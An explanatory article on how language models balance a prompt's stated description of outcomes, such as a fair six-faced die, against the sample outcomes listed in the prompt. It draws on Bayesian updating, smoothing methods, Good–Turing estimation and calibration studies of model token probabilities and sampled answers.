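# How language models weigh a stated description of possible outcomes against the samples in their prompt

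## What happens when a prompt says one thing and its examples show another?

A prompt can describe how the outcomes of a task come about, for example by listing what can happen or by stating a probability or a rule. It can also include samples, which are observed outcomes or worked examples. The description and the samples usually agree. When they conflict, perhaps because the description is out of date or there are too few samples to be representative, the model's answer depends on how much weight it gives each.

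Suppose a prompt states that a die has six faces, then lists twenty rolls in which 1, 2, 3 and 4 came up five times each and 5 and 6 never did. How much probability does the model give to a 5 or a 6 on the next roll?

A model could give 5 and 6 a combined probability of 0, their empirical frequency in the twenty rolls. It could instead give them a small probability, say 0.05, mostly following the rolls but allowing for outcomes that the description named and the samples never showed (phantom possibilities). How large that probability should be depends on what one assumed about the die before seeing the rolls. A third possible answer is one third, two faces out of six, as though the prompt contained no rolls. This answer assumes that all faces are equally likely, which doesn't follow from the description because a six-faced die may be loaded. If the die were fair, the probability of twenty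 rolls without a 5 or a 6 would be about 1 in 3,300.

Models differ in how they handle this conflict, and it matters whether they write out their reasoning before answering. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that observed coin flips outweighed a stated bias in small open models that answered immediately. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found that most of the newer models it tested gave a stated expectation roughly its proper weight, but only with reasoning enabled. This matters in practice because most working prompts describe a task without demonstrating it. Nguyen and colleagues list system prompts, user instructions, skill files for agents and earlier turns of a conversation as examples. They expect prompts to rely even more on descriptions as tasks get longer, because demonstrating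 a long task takes a lot of resources. An agent that starts from a description then collects its own samples as it works.

### Tokens and in-context learning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1). A separate step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Setting a parameter called temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, while setting it above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

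If the text ends with "The die lands on face number", the next token is the roll, and the probabilities of "1" to "6" are the model's forecast. Some outcomes take more than one token. Llama's tokenizer cuts "depression" into "de" and "pression", so the word's probability is the probability of "de" times the probability of "pression" given "de".

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that turn text into probabilities. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that these weights stay frozen while the model generates text, so a deployed model does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense. Its predictions still change with the prompt, and this adaptation is called in-context learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples, from one-shot and few-shot prompts, which contain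 one or several. In these terms, the die prompt has a description and twenty shots.

Samples can show a model which outcomes are possible, as well as how often each occurs. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in worked examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples still helped, partly by showing which labels exist. These models are old, and the result doesn't show that current ones ignore labels. But the finding applies directly to the die, because the twenty rolls suggest that the possible outcomes are the numbers 1 to 4, which conflicts with the description.

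Even a single sample that is consistent with the stated description can shift a model's forecast. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave ten open models a prompt almost identical to the die example, including a sentence stating that all six faces are equally likely. For one roll, Llama-3.3-70B gave each face a probability close to one sixth. When the prompt also reported an earlier roll of the same die, the model's forecast for the next roll became uneven, sometimes favouring the earlier number and sometimes the other numbers. The other models showed similar patterns. The correct forecast was still one sixth for each face, because one roll of a fair die doesn't affect the next.

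### Descriptions can be false, instructions cannot

Samples bear differently on different kinds of statement. A prompt might list the possible outcomes ("the die has six faces"), state a probability ("this die lands on 6 half the time"), give a rule that links inputs to outputs ("the red die always lands on an even number") or give an instruction ("answer with a number from 1 to 6").

If a prompt lists a die's possible outcomes as 1 to 6, a single 7 among the examples contradicts the list. Missing faces are weaker evidence. Each roll without a 5 or a 6 makes it less plausible that those faces can occur, but no number of rolls proves that they can't. No single roll can disprove a stated probability either, unless it is 0 or 1, though a long enough run can make it untenable in practice. If the prompt says the red die always lands on an even number, one odd roll disproves the rule, provided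 the roll was recorded correctly.

An instruction, unlike a description, makes no claim that could be false. Philosophers of language separate the content of an utterance from its force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the content that the door is shut, but a speaker uses the first to order someone to make it true and the second to assert that it already is. If a prompt says to answer from 1 to 6 and then shows twenty earlier answers of 7 and 8, those answers are evidence that somebody disobeyed, and perhaps that the writer no longer cares, but they cannot refute the instruction.

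In real prompts, it can be unclear whether a sentence describes the outputs or prescribes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat, and "Outputs are numbers from 1 to 6" is similarly ambiguous. A model that disregards that sentence after seeing a few 7s in the examples has either corrected a false description or disobeyed an instruction, and the wording alone doesn't settle which.

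Nguyen and colleagues do not distinguish instructions from descriptions. They define a description as anything in the prompt that carries information about the task without demonstrating it, and they point out that an instruction can be outdated or meant for another task. This is a fair objection to separating the two too sharply. Samples can be evidence against the claim that an instruction applies to the present task, even though the instruction itself is neither true nor false.

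### Three ways to read a model's expectation

The most direct way to measure the probability a model gives to a roll of 5 or 6 is to read the token probabilities at the point where the roll would appear and add those of "5" and "6". This takes one pass and can detect a probability as small as 0.001. Gupta and colleagues could use it only on open models, because closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude do not expose the token probabilities it requires. Some services show probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. A "5" with a probability of 0.02 may then be missing from the display, which looks the same as a probability of 0. Dixon (2026) calls such a continuation "unknown, not impossible" in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*.

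If a model has already written "I will go with 3" in its reasoning, the probabilities at the final answer show only that it is about to copy that choice. For this reason, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on sampled outputs in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*.

Repeated sampling means running the same prompt many times, each time from scratch, and counting the answers. It works on any model, with or without reasoning, and it measures what a user would see. However, it measures small probabilities poorly. If the true chance of a 5 or a 6 is 0.01, then 200 runs will produce neither face about 13 percent of the time.

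The remaining option is to ask the model, "What is the probability that the next roll is a 5 or a 6?" This takes one call. The model returns text about a probability, and Dixon warns that this text may reflect rounding or instruction-following conventions.

When a model answers without reasoning at temperature 1, repeated samples and token probabilities have to agree up to noise, because the samples are drawn from those probabilities. The model's answer when asked to describe the distribution can differ from both. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose A with probability 0.70 and B with 0.30. It chose A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Its token probabilities matched the samples, and on some of their targets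 the leading option was ahead by odds of more than a million to one.

Part of the explanation is that the methods test different things. Always answering A is a poor way to sample from a 70/30 distribution, but it is the right answer to "which is likelier?". A medical example from Mondal and colleagues shows how much the wording matters. They gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics implying that a hospital worker called Sam has about a 15 percent chance of burnout and an 11 percent chance of anxiety. On a multiple-choice question about anxiety, the model put 99.96 percent probability on the correct figure. When the text stopped just before the name of the condition Sam was "most likely to suffer from", it put 99.08 percent on anxiety. The model was right to concentrate on one answer, since the phrase calls for the single most likely condition, but it chose the wrong one. A good forecast after "The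 die lands on face number" should instead spread probability across the faces. A researcher who reads token probabilities has to check whether the prompt calls for the most likely outcome or a distribution over outcomes.

The linguists Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy reported a more general gap in 2023. According to *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), they found that the judgements models give when asked differ from their token probabilities, and that the difference grows as the request becomes less like plain next-word prediction.

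The probabilities a model states can still be informative. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in medicine, a social deduction game and social science. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. This worked well for the most capable models, with the predictions ranking 80 to 95 percent of comparisons correctly. Directly stated probabilities were relatively good measures of that belief in these models, but less good in weaker ones. Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token confidence is better. One reason, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that the result can change with how the comparison is measured, even for identical answers.

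The way an effect is measured can also change its size without changing its direction. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares two methods of implanting in a model the belief that certain fictional entities are real. In Llama-3.3-70B, one method trailed the other by 33.8 percentage points when measured by token probabilities, and by 15.8 when measured by sampled answers. For the die, it seems safest to count an agent's actions when the goal is to predict what it will do, and to use token probabilities when the goal is to learn whether 5 and 6 retain any probability at all.

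### Total variation distance and renormalisation

Studies in this area mostly report one number for how far a model's distribution lies from a target, the total variation distance. To compute it, take the difference in probability for each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

If the target is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B and the model always answers A, each probability is off by 0.30, and the distance, which is half the sum of these differences, is also 0.30. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes it equivalently as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

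For the die, the observed frequencies (a quarter on each of 1 to 4) are one third away from a fair die. A model that splits 0.05 evenly between 5 and 6, and the rest evenly among 1 to 4, is 0.28 from the fair die and only 0.05 from the frequencies. The distance easily separates a model that follows the description from one that follows the rolls, but it barely changes if the model still gives 5 and 6 a little probability. Sampling noise makes that little probability even harder to detect, since even 200 rolls of a fair die are on average about 0.06 away from fair. Arabi and colleagues subtract the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. To detect a small probability on 5 and 6, it is simpler to measure it directly.

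The model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, but the researcher cares about only six tokens. Before computing a distance, researchers usually renormalise by dividing each listed outcome's probability by the total for all listed outcomes, so that they sum to 1. Suppose the digits 1 to 4 get 0.38 between them, 5 and 6 get 0.02, and the other 0.60 goes elsewhere. Renormalisation turns this into 0.95 and 0.05. A model that originally put 0.95 and 0.05 on the digits would get the same score, so the score doesn't reflect the missing 0.60. If much of that 0.60 was on the words "five" and "six", the figure of 0.05 is far too low.

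Mondal and colleagues measured how much probability their renormalisation discarded. For dice, it averaged about 0.02 or less in every model. In the medical scenario, it reached 0.25 for Mistral-Small-24B, which tended to open its answer with the asterisks that mark bold type. The dice figure is small enough for most purposes, but it is not much smaller than the remainder that a phantom possibility might leave.

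The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher lists. If the list includes only the faces that appeared in the samples, the measured probability of 5 and 6 will be exactly 0 whatever the model does. The calculation can also make that probability too high. Gupta and colleagues divide by the total, as above, and criticise an earlier study for exponentiating the probabilities first, which makes small values more nearly equal. If a model gives 5 and 6 a combined probability of 0.05, the earlier study's formula raises it to 0.29, so a model that had followed the rolls would appear to have followed the description.

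Tracking the probability a model gives to answers outside the listed outcomes avoids most of this. Dixon combines the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing, such as "5" and "five", and reports the probability of unlisted answers separately. Arabi and colleagues add a category for invalid answers with a target probability of 0, so answering "7" or writing a sentence about dice moves the model further from the target.

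## What should an ideal reasoner do when the samples contradict the description?

Suppose a prompt describes a coin as fair and then lists twenty flips, sixteen of them heads. A fair coin produces sixteen or more heads in about one in 170 runs of twenty flips, so the flips cast real doubt on the description without refuting it. Probability theory provides a rule for updating a forecast as evidence comes in, but there is no single correct forecast for the next flip, because the result also depends on how far the reasoner trusted the description before seeing the flips.

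### The Beta update

An ideal reasoner uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed flips, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a coin, the hypotheses are the possible values of θ, the chance of heads, between 0 and 1. The usual prior over θ is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1), where a and b set its shape. If a and b are equal, the distribution centres on one half, and the larger they are, the more tightly it clusters there.

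A particular sequence of n flips with k heads has probability θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k). Multiplying the prior by this gives

θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1) × θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k) = θ^(a+k−1) (1−θ)^(b+n−k−1)

which is another Beta distribution, with a+k in place of a and b+n−k in place of b. Updating therefore amounts to adding the observed heads to a and the observed tails to b. The probability of heads on the next flip is the mean of the new distribution, (a+k)/(a+b+n). Gupta and colleagues use this calculation as their yardstick for the coin forecasts of language models.

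In the formula, a and b act like flips that the reasoner saw before the first real one. Someone who gives the word "fair" the weight of twenty flips sets both to 10, as though ten heads and ten tails had already come up. The forecast after sixteen heads in twenty depends heavily on that choice:

| Weight of "fair", in imaginary flips | a and b | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17/22 = 0.77 |
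| 20 | 10 | 26/40 = 0.65 |
| 200 | 100 | 116/220 = 0.53 |
| Complete certainty | no finite value | 0.50 |

Each forecast is an average of the described chance, 0.5, and the empirical frequency, 0.8, weighted by the numbers of imaginary and real flips. With twenty of each, the forecast is 0.65, halfway between the two. The number of imaginary flips is fixed, so real flips eventually outnumber them. If the coin kept landing heads 80 percent of the time, the reasoner with 200 imaginary flips would forecast 0.77 after 2,000 real flips.

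In the top row, setting a and b to 1 makes every value of θ equally likely beforehand. This is also a common choice when there is no description, so a reasoner who makes it here has in effect ignored the word "fair". The mathematics doesn't make 2 a worse choice than 200. A reason to prefer one has to come from elsewhere, such as knowing who wrote the description and whether they had tested the coin. Effective sample size, the measure that Nguyen and colleagues apply to models, is also based on the idea of measuring a description's weight in samples.

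### Certainty about the chance

The last row of the table follows from a principle in the philosophy of probability. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), imagines someone who is sure that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads at noon. But the coin has a displaced centre of mass, it has landed heads 86 times in 100, and duplicates of it have landed heads about 90 percent of the time over thousands of tosses. Lewis says that if the person somehow remains sure of the chance, their confidence in heads should still be 50 percent. This evidence bears on the next toss only by bearing on the chance, so if it has not changed the person's opinion of the chance, it should not change their forecast.

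Lewis generalised this into the Principal Principle. Let A be an outcome, X the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E any admissible evidence. Then a reasonable initial degree of belief C satisfies

C(A | X and E) = x

Earlier flips and facts about the coin's shape are admissible. A reliable report that the noon toss landed heads is inadmissible, because it bears directly on the outcome. The principle needs this restriction because, as Schwarz points out in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, someone whose evidence includes the fact that A is false must give A probability 0, whatever its chance was.

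Lewis conceded that a person who stayed certain of the chance after 86 heads in 100 might be unreasonably stubborn. The principle does not recommend such certainty, and he compared it to a moral code that forbids robbery but adds that anyone who robs should rob only the rich. For a person who is unsure of the chance, the forecast is an average of the possible chances, weighted by how strongly the person believes in each. In Lewis's example, a person has 27 percent belief in a chance of 50 percent, 22 percent in a chance of 35 percent and 51 percent in a chance of 80 percent, so the forecast for heads is 62 percent.

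Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis, so a hypothesis that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. If a reasoner is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones has an even chance of a 1 at each place, then after 100 zeros in a row its forecast for the next place is still one half. To rule out such certainty, Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, required that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them gets a prior probability of 0. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The rule exempts matters of logic, such as the millionth digit of π, which a long calculation can properly settle.

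A reasoner can make the same mistake by treating a list of outcomes as certain. Suppose it is certain that a die has faces 1 to 6 and then finds a 7 among the rolls. Every hypothesis it was considering gave that roll probability 0, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and yields no new belief. If the reasoner had given even a one-in-a-million probability to the list being wrong in a way that allows a 7, it would now conclude that the list is wrong.

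Cromwell's rule is hard to obey completely. Lindley lets the reasoner spread some belief over every value of θ, which fixes the problem of the 100 zeros. Then he supposes that zeros and ones alternate perfectly. Half of the outcomes are ones, so the forecast stays close to one half, although almost anyone would expect a 1 after a 0. Adding hypotheses in which each outcome depends on the one before handles alternation but not an endless repetition of 0, 1, 1, and longer patterns cause the same problem for larger sets of hypotheses. Any set small enough to calculate with leaves something out. Lindley's practical advice was to use a simple model while it remains very probable, because a probability ε that it is wrong shifts any forecast by less than 2ε. He also advised being ready to drop the model when unexpected data raise ε.

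### Outcomes that the samples never show

For a die, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. Each face i starts with an imaginary count aᵢ. If face i then comes up nᵢ times, the probability that the next roll lands on it is (aᵢ + nᵢ) divided by the sum of all imaginary and real counts. Setting every aᵢ to 1 treats all combinations of face probabilities as equally likely before any rolls. If sixty rolls then produce only 1, 2, 3 and 4, faces 5 and 6 each have a count of 1 out of 66, so the probability that the next roll is a 5 or a 6 is 2/66, or about 3 percent.

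This method, which engineers call add-one smoothing, descends from the rule of succession. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), reasoned that if an event has happened on all m occasions, and every value of its chance was equally likely beforehand, it will happen next time with probability (m+1)/(m+2). Counting 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days, he put the odds of the sun rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, remarks that Laplace has perhaps received more ridicule for this than for anything else he wrote. His critics tend to skip his next sentence, which adds that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. He meant his calculation for someone who has only the count, and a person with a trustworthy description of the mechanism should do far better.

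Zabell credits the English philosopher W. E. Johnson with giving the many-outcome version a better justification. For t possible outcomes and M trials, an outcome seen m times has probability (m+1)/(M+t). Johnson later replaced the 1 with any positive number k, giving (m+k)/(M+kt). He derived this formula by assuming that an outcome's probability depends only on its own count and the total number of trials, not on how the remaining trials divide among the other outcomes. That assumption doesn't determine k, which strongly affects the probability of unseen faces. After the sixty rolls, the combined probability of 5 and 6 is 0.3 percent with k = 0.1, 3 percent with k = 1 and 17 percent with k = 10. Like the imaginary flips for the coin, k measures how firmly the reasoner believed, before any rolls, that the six faces come up equally often.

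The number of outcomes listed also affects the answer. If a twenty-faced die has shown only 1 to 4 in sixty rolls, add-one smoothing gives the sixteen missing faces a combined probability of 16/80, or 20 percent. With the same rolls from an ordinary die, it gives the two missing faces 3 percent. Gale and Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, object that adding small quantities to counts has no principled justification and can produce wildly inaccurate estimates. Their objection seems right when a researcher has drawn up the list of categories for convenience, but weaker for a die, because there is a physical reason to count six faces and perhaps some reason to think them similar.

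Maximum likelihood uses no prior, so there is no k to choose. Its estimates are the probabilities that make the observed data most likely, which are the empirical frequencies, so 5 and 6 get exactly 0. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* shows why this is awkward when someone has to act on the estimate. In its example, none of 167 patients given a new medical contrast agent has had a serious reaction, and a doctor must choose between that agent and an older one. The maximum likelihood estimate of the risk is 0. By the rule of three, a common rule of thumb, the risk is at most 3/167, or 1.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Neither number is an obvious basis for the choice, since the first implies no risk and the second is an upper limit. The rule of succession would give 1/169, about 0.6 percent.

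Zero probability estimates cause practical problems in language processing. Lee (1997), in *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, cites a study of 350 million words of English which estimated that 14 percent of the three-word sequences in any new sample would be absent from those 350 million words. A speech recogniser built on maximum likelihood would treat these sequences as impossible. Lee points out that a system that rejected one sentence in seven would be unusable.

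Adding one to the count of every three-word sequence in English is unattractive because nobody can list them all. Good–Turing estimation doesn't need a list. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagines catching N animals, n₁ of which belong to species caught exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then approximately n₁/N. Good credited Alan Turing with the formula behind this result. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why it works by setting aside each animal in turn and checking whether its species appears among the rest. If it doesn't, that animal would have counted as a new species had it been caught last. This is true of exactly the n₁ animals whose species were caught once.

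*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests the Good–Turing estimate on five simulated samples, each of 100 whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000. In these samples, 86, 96, 92, 84 and 90 values appeared exactly once, so Good–Turing puts the chance that the next draw is a new value at between 84 and 96 percent. The true chance was between 90 and 91 percent each time.

Good–Turing doesn't help with the die, however. When sixty rolls have landed about fifteen times on each of 1 to 4, no face has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new face is 0, the same as under maximum likelihood. Good warned that his results apply better when n₁, the number of outcomes seen exactly once, is larger. The method also doesn't use a list of possible outcomes, so stating that the die has six faces doesn't change the estimate. It suits a different kind of prompt, such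 as a log of sixty software errors in which twelve kinds of error occur once each. The estimated chance that the next error is of a new kind would then be about 20 percent.

A reasoner can combine the description with the samples. Lee describes how Katz used Good–Turing counts to decide how much probability to set aside for unseen word pairs, then divided that amount according to how common the second word is in general. A reasoner could instead divide it according to the description.

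### A description that may be about the wrong die

Imaginary rolls suit a reasoner who thinks the description is roughly right. But often the reasoner doubts that the description applies at all, since it may accurately describe a different die, or this die before somebody altered it. In that case, more trust in the description should not simply mean more imaginary rolls.

Nguyen and colleagues model this as a mixture. With probability p, the description's reliability, the task comes from the prior that the description implies, Q_desc. With probability 1−p, it comes from a baseline prior Q₀ that ignores the description:

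prior = p Q_desc + (1−p) Q₀

They note that statisticians use the same two-part form in clinical trials to include outside information that may not apply to the trial's patients. Bayes' rule updates the weight on each part as samples arrive, and the forecast is the weighted average of the two parts' forecasts.

Laplace had already worked out a small case. An urn holds two balls, each either black or white. Someone draws a ball, replaces it, draws again, and gets white both times. If both balls are white, two white draws were certain. If only one is, they had a probability of 1/4. Assuming the two hypotheses were equally likely before the draws, their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5, and the probability of white on a third draw is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

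For the die, put 0.9 on the hypothesis that it is a fair six-faced die and 0.1 on a die that shows only 1 to 4, equally often. Before any rolls, a 5 or a 6 has a probability of 0.9 × 1/3, or 30 percent. Each roll between 1 and 4 had a probability of 1/6 on the first hypothesis and 1/4 on the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the fair die by 2/3. Those odds start at 9 to 1. Five rolls cut them to about 1.2 to 1, and a sixth makes the restricted die the more probable one. After n such rolls,

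P(5 or 6 next) = 1/3 × 0.9 (2/3)ⁿ / (0.9 (2/3)ⁿ + 0.1)

The table below compares this with add-one smoothing. The last column compares a weaker description, in which the six faces need not be equally likely, with a four-faced die of unknown bias.

| Rolls so far, all from 1 to 4 | Add one to each count | 0.9 fair die, 0.1 only 1 to 4 equally often | 0.9 six faces of unknown bias, 0.1 four faces of unknown bias |
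|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 3.0% | about 1 in 12 billion | 0.1% |

After five rolls, add-one smoothing and the fair-die mixture happen to agree, but by twenty they differ by a factor of more than 80. This is because the mixture, shown in the third column, allows only two values for the combined chance of a 5 or a 6, one third and zero. Twenty rolls without either face are about 3,300 times more likely if the chance is zero, so almost all of the mixture's probability shifts to that value.

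Add-one smoothing allows every probability in between. A die that lands on 5 or 6 2 percent of the time has about a two-in-three chance of showing neither face in twenty rolls, so the rolls hardly count against it. Because small positive chances like this remain plausible for a long time, the forecast falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rolls, whereas the fair-die mixture's forecast falls exponentially.

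Add-one smoothing also assigns probability 0 to the exact claim that 5 and 6 never occur. Zabell explains that, under Laplace's prior, the proposition that the sun will rise every day forever likewise has probability 0, however many sunrises have been observed. Even the probability that it rises every day for the next 4,000 years is only 0.56 on Laplace's own figures. In 1919 Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed putting a lump of prior probability on "always" and "never". The 0.1 on a die without a 5 or a 6 is such a lump. When the reasoner also allows for a loaded die, as in the last column of the table, the forecast drops faster than under add-one smoothing and, in the long run, far more slowly than under the fair-die mixture.

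A bare list of outcomes is much harder to discredit than a list with a claim of fairness. After twenty rolls, a reasoner told "six faces" still gives 5 and 6 about twenty times as much probability as one told "a fair six-faced die", if each description has a reliability of 0.9.

The answer depends just as heavily on the alternative. A reasoner might keep a probability of 0.9 on the fair die but give the remaining 0.1 to a six-faced die of unknown bias. After twenty rolls, five on each of 1 to 4, it would put the probability of a 5 or a 6 next at about 23 percent. The alternative spreads its probability over every kind of loaded die, most of which would have produced some other pattern, so these rolls are only about six times more probable under it than under the fair die. The fair die therefore remains the more probable explanation. After sixty rolls, fifteen on each of the four faces, the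 fair die's probability is negligible and the forecast falls to the 3 percent that add-one smoothing gives. "I trust the description 90 percent" is therefore only part of a prior, which must also specify what the reasoner expects if the description is wrong.

Lindley makes a related point about when to suspect a model. Under a coin-tossing model, a sequence with ones at exactly the prime-numbered places is as improbable as a perfectly alternating sequence of the same length. Lindley thinks a scientist would react differently to the two, because only the alternating sequence has a plausible alternative explanation to investigate. He adds that every set of data is unusual in some respect, so the test is whether something reasonable would explain it better.

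The priors also respond differently to a single contrary roll. If a 5 turns up after twenty rolls of 1 to 4, the restricted die is impossible, and the fair-die mixture's probability of a 5 or 6 on the next roll jumps from 0.1 percent to one third. With add-one smoothing, that probability rises from 7.7 to 11 percent. The mixture's jump is right if the die could only have been fair or restricted. For most real dice it would be an overreaction, which happens because the mixture breaks Cromwell's rule by giving zero probability to every die in between.

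### Doubts about the samples

All these calculations multiply the probabilities of separate rolls, which is valid only if the rolls are independent once the die's properties are fixed. Suppose the twenty entries are really five rolls, each logged four times. The fair-die mixture should then give 18 percent, whereas treating the entries as twenty separate rolls gives 0.1 percent. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* mentions a similar problem in counting animals, which may move in herds, flocks or swarms.

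The samples must also come from the same process the reasoner is forecasting. Laplace observed that if somebody changes the coin at every throw, past throws can't help predict future ones. Johnson's version of this requirement, now called exchangeability, is that the reasoner considers every ordering of the same results equally probable. According to Zabell, observing the world is like drawing balls from an urn to the extent that the reasoner judges the observations exchangeable. If a prompt lists rolls from before and after a die was repaired, those rolls are not exchangeable.

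Selection weakens the evidence more than either, and it is common in prompts because people who write worked examples usually pick them. Suppose the writer left out every 5 and 6, perhaps to keep the examples simple. A fair die filtered this way shows each of 1 to 4 a quarter of the time, just as the restricted die does. The two hypotheses predict the list equally well, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the probability of a 5 or a 6 on the next roll stays at 30 percent, however long the list gets.

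People seem to be sensitive to how examples are produced. Psychologists distinguish strong sampling, in which examples come from within the category the learner is trying to identify, from weak sampling, in which they arise without regard to it. Under strong sampling, but not weak sampling, the absence of some kind of example is evidence that the category doesn't include it. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which learners generalised differently from the same examples depending on whether the examples came from someone who knew the word's meaning.

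*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* reports a similar result for judgements about how widely a property extends. When the examples resembled one another, people who believed someone had chosen them deliberately generalised less widely than people who believed they had arisen at random, as a Bayesian model predicts. The evidence on sentences that learners never encounter is more mixed. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, learners completed sentences from a set of options, and those under weak sampling were more likely to accept a construction that had never appeared. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p < .05), and it did not appear in an earlier task in which learners produced sentences themselves.

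A reasoner rarely knows whether somebody filtered the samples, and even a modest suspicion changes the forecast. Return to the fair-die mixture after twenty rolls, and add a 10 percent chance that whoever compiled the list dropped any 5s and 6s. Three explanations now compete:

- a fair die with an honest list, which had a prior probability of 0.81 but predicted these rolls very badly;
- a fair die with a filtered list, at 0.09;
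- the restricted die, at 0.10.

The second and third hypotheses predicted the rolls equally well and end up with nearly equal probabilities. The probability that the next roll is a 5 or a 6 is now about 16 percent, up from 0.1 percent when the reasoner accepted the list as stated.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that much of the robustness of human belief has this structure. People can test a belief only together with auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the data are sound, so a failed prediction may be partly the fault of those hypotheses. He thinks that defending a belief this way can be rational, though others see only motivated reasoning. In the die example, this defence cannot protect the description against every possible set of samples, because it is only as strong as the reasoner's prior suspicion of filtering. If the reasoner had put the chance of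 filtering at one in a thousand, the probability of a 5 or a 6 would be 0.4 percent, and the restricted die would be by far the best explanation.

These forecasts are for the next roll of the die. The next entry on the list needs a different forecast if the same person keeps choosing which rolls to write down. With the 10 percent suspicion, the probability that the next entry is a 5 or a 6 is about 0.04 percent, because a filtered list will never contain one. A language model that continues a list of rolls is predicting entries, so it could give "5" almost no probability while still treating the die as six-sided.

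## Can models act on a stated distribution when nothing contradicts it?

Suppose a prompt states that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, lists twenty flips, half of them tails, and asks for the next flip. The model answers heads in all 200 calls. If it also answers heads every time when the prompt lists no flips, its answers don't show whether it favored the description over the flips. A test of conflict between the two therefore needs a baseline that measures what the model does with the description alone.

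Acting on a stated distribution involves three abilities, and a model can have one without the others: stating the distribution when asked, assigning the outcomes token probabilities that match it, and producing draws that match it over many separate calls.

### Marbles in a bag

In an early test of token probabilities, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The text stopped just before the colour of the marble drawn. The probability of red should have been just over 50 percent, but GPT-4o assigned it 99.7 percent.

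The experiments used 165,000 marble prompts of this kind, along with smaller sets of word problems and numbers drawn from an interval. For the marbles and word problems, a crude rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous option came closer to the right probabilities than any of the 12 chat models. Word order also affected the answers. When the prompt named purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles. When white came first, it mostly favoured the more numerous colour.

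Eight of the models came in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which had further training (called post-training) to follow requests. Tuning made the models much more likely to name one of the listed colours (the share rose from 0.36 to 0.99 in Mixtral 8x7B), but it also made them overconfident about which one. On the marble prompts, the tuned models' distributions had on average less than half the entropy, a measure of spread, of the correct distributions.

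### One answer in 200 calls

Jang and colleagues examined draws as well. The 70/30 choice that gpt-4o always answered with A was one of several distributions they requested, with 200 separate calls for each:

| Distribution requested | Answers |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option in 98% of calls |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
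| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first option every time |
| 1 to 5 equally often | One number in 94% of calls |

These are instructions about the model's own outputs, whereas the marble prompts described a bag. The failure looks much the same in both.

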